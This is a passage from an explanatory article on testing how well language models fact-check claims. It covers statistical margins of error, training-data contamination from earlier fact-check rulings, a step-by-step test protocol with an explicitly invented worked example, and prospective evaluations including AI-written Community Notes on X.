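*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* used 154 claims in its final comparison, which gives a 95% margin of error of at most 1.96 × √(0.25/154) ≈ 0.079, or about 8 points either way. The best accuracy in that comparison, 63.6%, is therefore compatible with a true accuracy between 56% and 71%. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 68%, which is within that range. Only 49 claims had a label other than "refuted", so recall on those has a margin of up to 14 points. Reducing the margin for overall accuracy to 3 points would take about 1,070 claims.

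Two models are easier to compare when they answer the same claims, because only the claims that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If, out of 154 claims, one model alone is right on 20 and the other alone is right on 10, the first leads by 6.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 6.9 points. Even this margin assumes that the claims are independent, which isn't true if five of them are versions of the same hoax.

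### A protocol

A tester who wants to know how a model would do on claims that nobody has checked could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the intended use, because it determines the claims, the labels and the penalty for errors. A tool that matches old hoaxes to existing rulings needs a different test.
2. Record the dates of the event, the claim, the earliest ruling by any organisation, and each piece of evidence.
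3. Sort the claims into three groups: those with a ruling from before the model's cutoff, those with only the event before it, and those about later events. Balance true and false claims within each group.
4. Run every claim closed-book, with point-in-time evidence, and with unrestricted search. Ask for a best guess in the closed-book run, since an abstention would hide what the model remembers. Allow "not enough information" in the others.
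5. Give the closed-book test to a control model as well.
6. For some of the newest claims, add an edited version that reverses the verdict. In separate runs, remove or reverse the evidence.
7. Report each group and condition separately, with recall for each label, abstentions and margins of error.

### One set of results, worked through

The following percentages are invented. Each group has 400 claims, half of them true. The control model is similar to the tested one except that its training data ends before any of the events.

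| Condition | Ruling before cutoff | Only event before cutoff | Event after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, control model | 58% | 57% | 54% |
| Closed-book, tested model | 78% | 69% | 55% |
| Point-in-time evidence, tested model | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Unrestricted search, tested model | 94% | 92% | 91% |

In the closed-book runs, the tested model's accuracy falls by 23 points from the oldest group of claims to the newest. The control model's accuracy falls by only 4 points, so harder claims probably do not explain most of the drop. The tested model also leads by only one point on events that neither model could have read about, so it is probably not just a better guesser.

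The tested model leads the control by 20 points on claims with a ruling from before the cutoff, and by 12 points on claims where the training data could contain news of the event but no ruling. If the two groups had similar news coverage, the 8-point difference estimates how much the rulings themselves contributed. The tester can conclude that the training text helped, but the estimate's margin of error is about 9 points, which is too large to conclude that memorized verdicts contributed.

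For the intended use, the last column matters most. Evidence raises accuracy from 55% to 72% on the same claims, so guessing and stored knowledge can't account for the whole score. Unrestricted search adds another 19 points, which could come from published rulings, later evidence or useful pages that the date filter had removed. If the tester repeats the search with every page that states the ruling blocked, and accuracy falls from 91% to 78%, then about 13 of the 19 points depended on those pages.

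The tester takes the 288 new claims that the model got right with point-in-time evidence. Without the evidence, the model abstains on 85% of them, and with reversed evidence it reverses its verdict on 80%. A model that abstained whenever it saw no documents but otherwise answered from the claim's wording would pass the removal test and fail the reversal test, so the reversal result rules out that explanation for most claims.

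The model labels 72% of the original claims correctly, but it labels both the original and the edited version correctly in only 45% of pairs. It does not give every claim the same label, but it often relies on the general meaning of the evidence and misses the changed word or number.

The newsroom should therefore expect about 72% accuracy, give or take 4 points, on claims like these with evidence of this quality. It should also have someone check words such as "all". A developer who tested only the old claims with unrestricted search would have reported 94% accuracy.

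### Recording verdicts before the ruling

The protocol still relies on date filters and on claims whose answers the tester already knows. A prospective test avoids both by recording the model's verdict before any organisation has published a ruling. The tester fixes the model version and the instructions, lets the model search, and saves its verdict with the pages it read and a time stamp that nobody can alter. Once a ruling appears, the tester compares it with the model's verdict. The model could not have remembered the ruling, looked it up, or used evidence that emerged later. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus also record people's probabilities while the outcome is unknown. Full Fact's reporters do something similar when they question chatbots just before publishing an article.

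The largest live example is on X, whose Community Notes feature lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. An algorithm then selects the notes that raters broadly find helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers ran their own AI writer there from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and the researchers compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. The results were hard to compare directly because AI and human notes tended to arrive at different times, so the researchers also looked only at raters who had rated every note on a post. Among those raters, the AI notes scored significantly higher for helpfulness. By September 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI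 Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) had reported that AI writers improved both the speed of notes and the yield of those that X displays.

X users rate a note after the AI has written it, so the AI can't have memorized the ratings, though it may have found an existing fact-check of the same rumour. The ratings are also not a substitute for fact-checkers' rulings, because they measure whether people with different political views find a note helpful, and people can find a note helpful even when it is wrong. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared Community Notes contributors with users who rely on professional fact-checks to correct posts. The two groups rarely dealt with the same post, and when they did, their verdicts agreed 80.2% of the time.

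A prospective test is slow and produces small samples. Checking one nontrivial claim by hand can take from a day or two to two weeks, according to *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (2021). PolitiFact published 10,710 fact-checks between January 2016 and August 2022, or about 134 a month. If 11% confirm the claim they check, that gives only about 15 true claims a month. Estimating recall on true claims to within 10 points takes roughly 96 true claims, so a tester who worked with PolitiFact alone would wait more than six months, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. Working with many organisations shortens the wait but brings back the differences between their labels.

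A private test set would be quicker, but Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that secrecy makes results harder for outsiders to verify.

A model may already have information about the event behind a claim, even if its verdict is recorded before any fact-checker publishes one. For example, a model asked in December 2025 about the cancelled fireworks and the walrus could have answered from the BBC's 2022 reports before any fact-checker had published a ruling. Even a prospective test therefore needs to record the date of each event and separately score claims about events after the model's cutoff.
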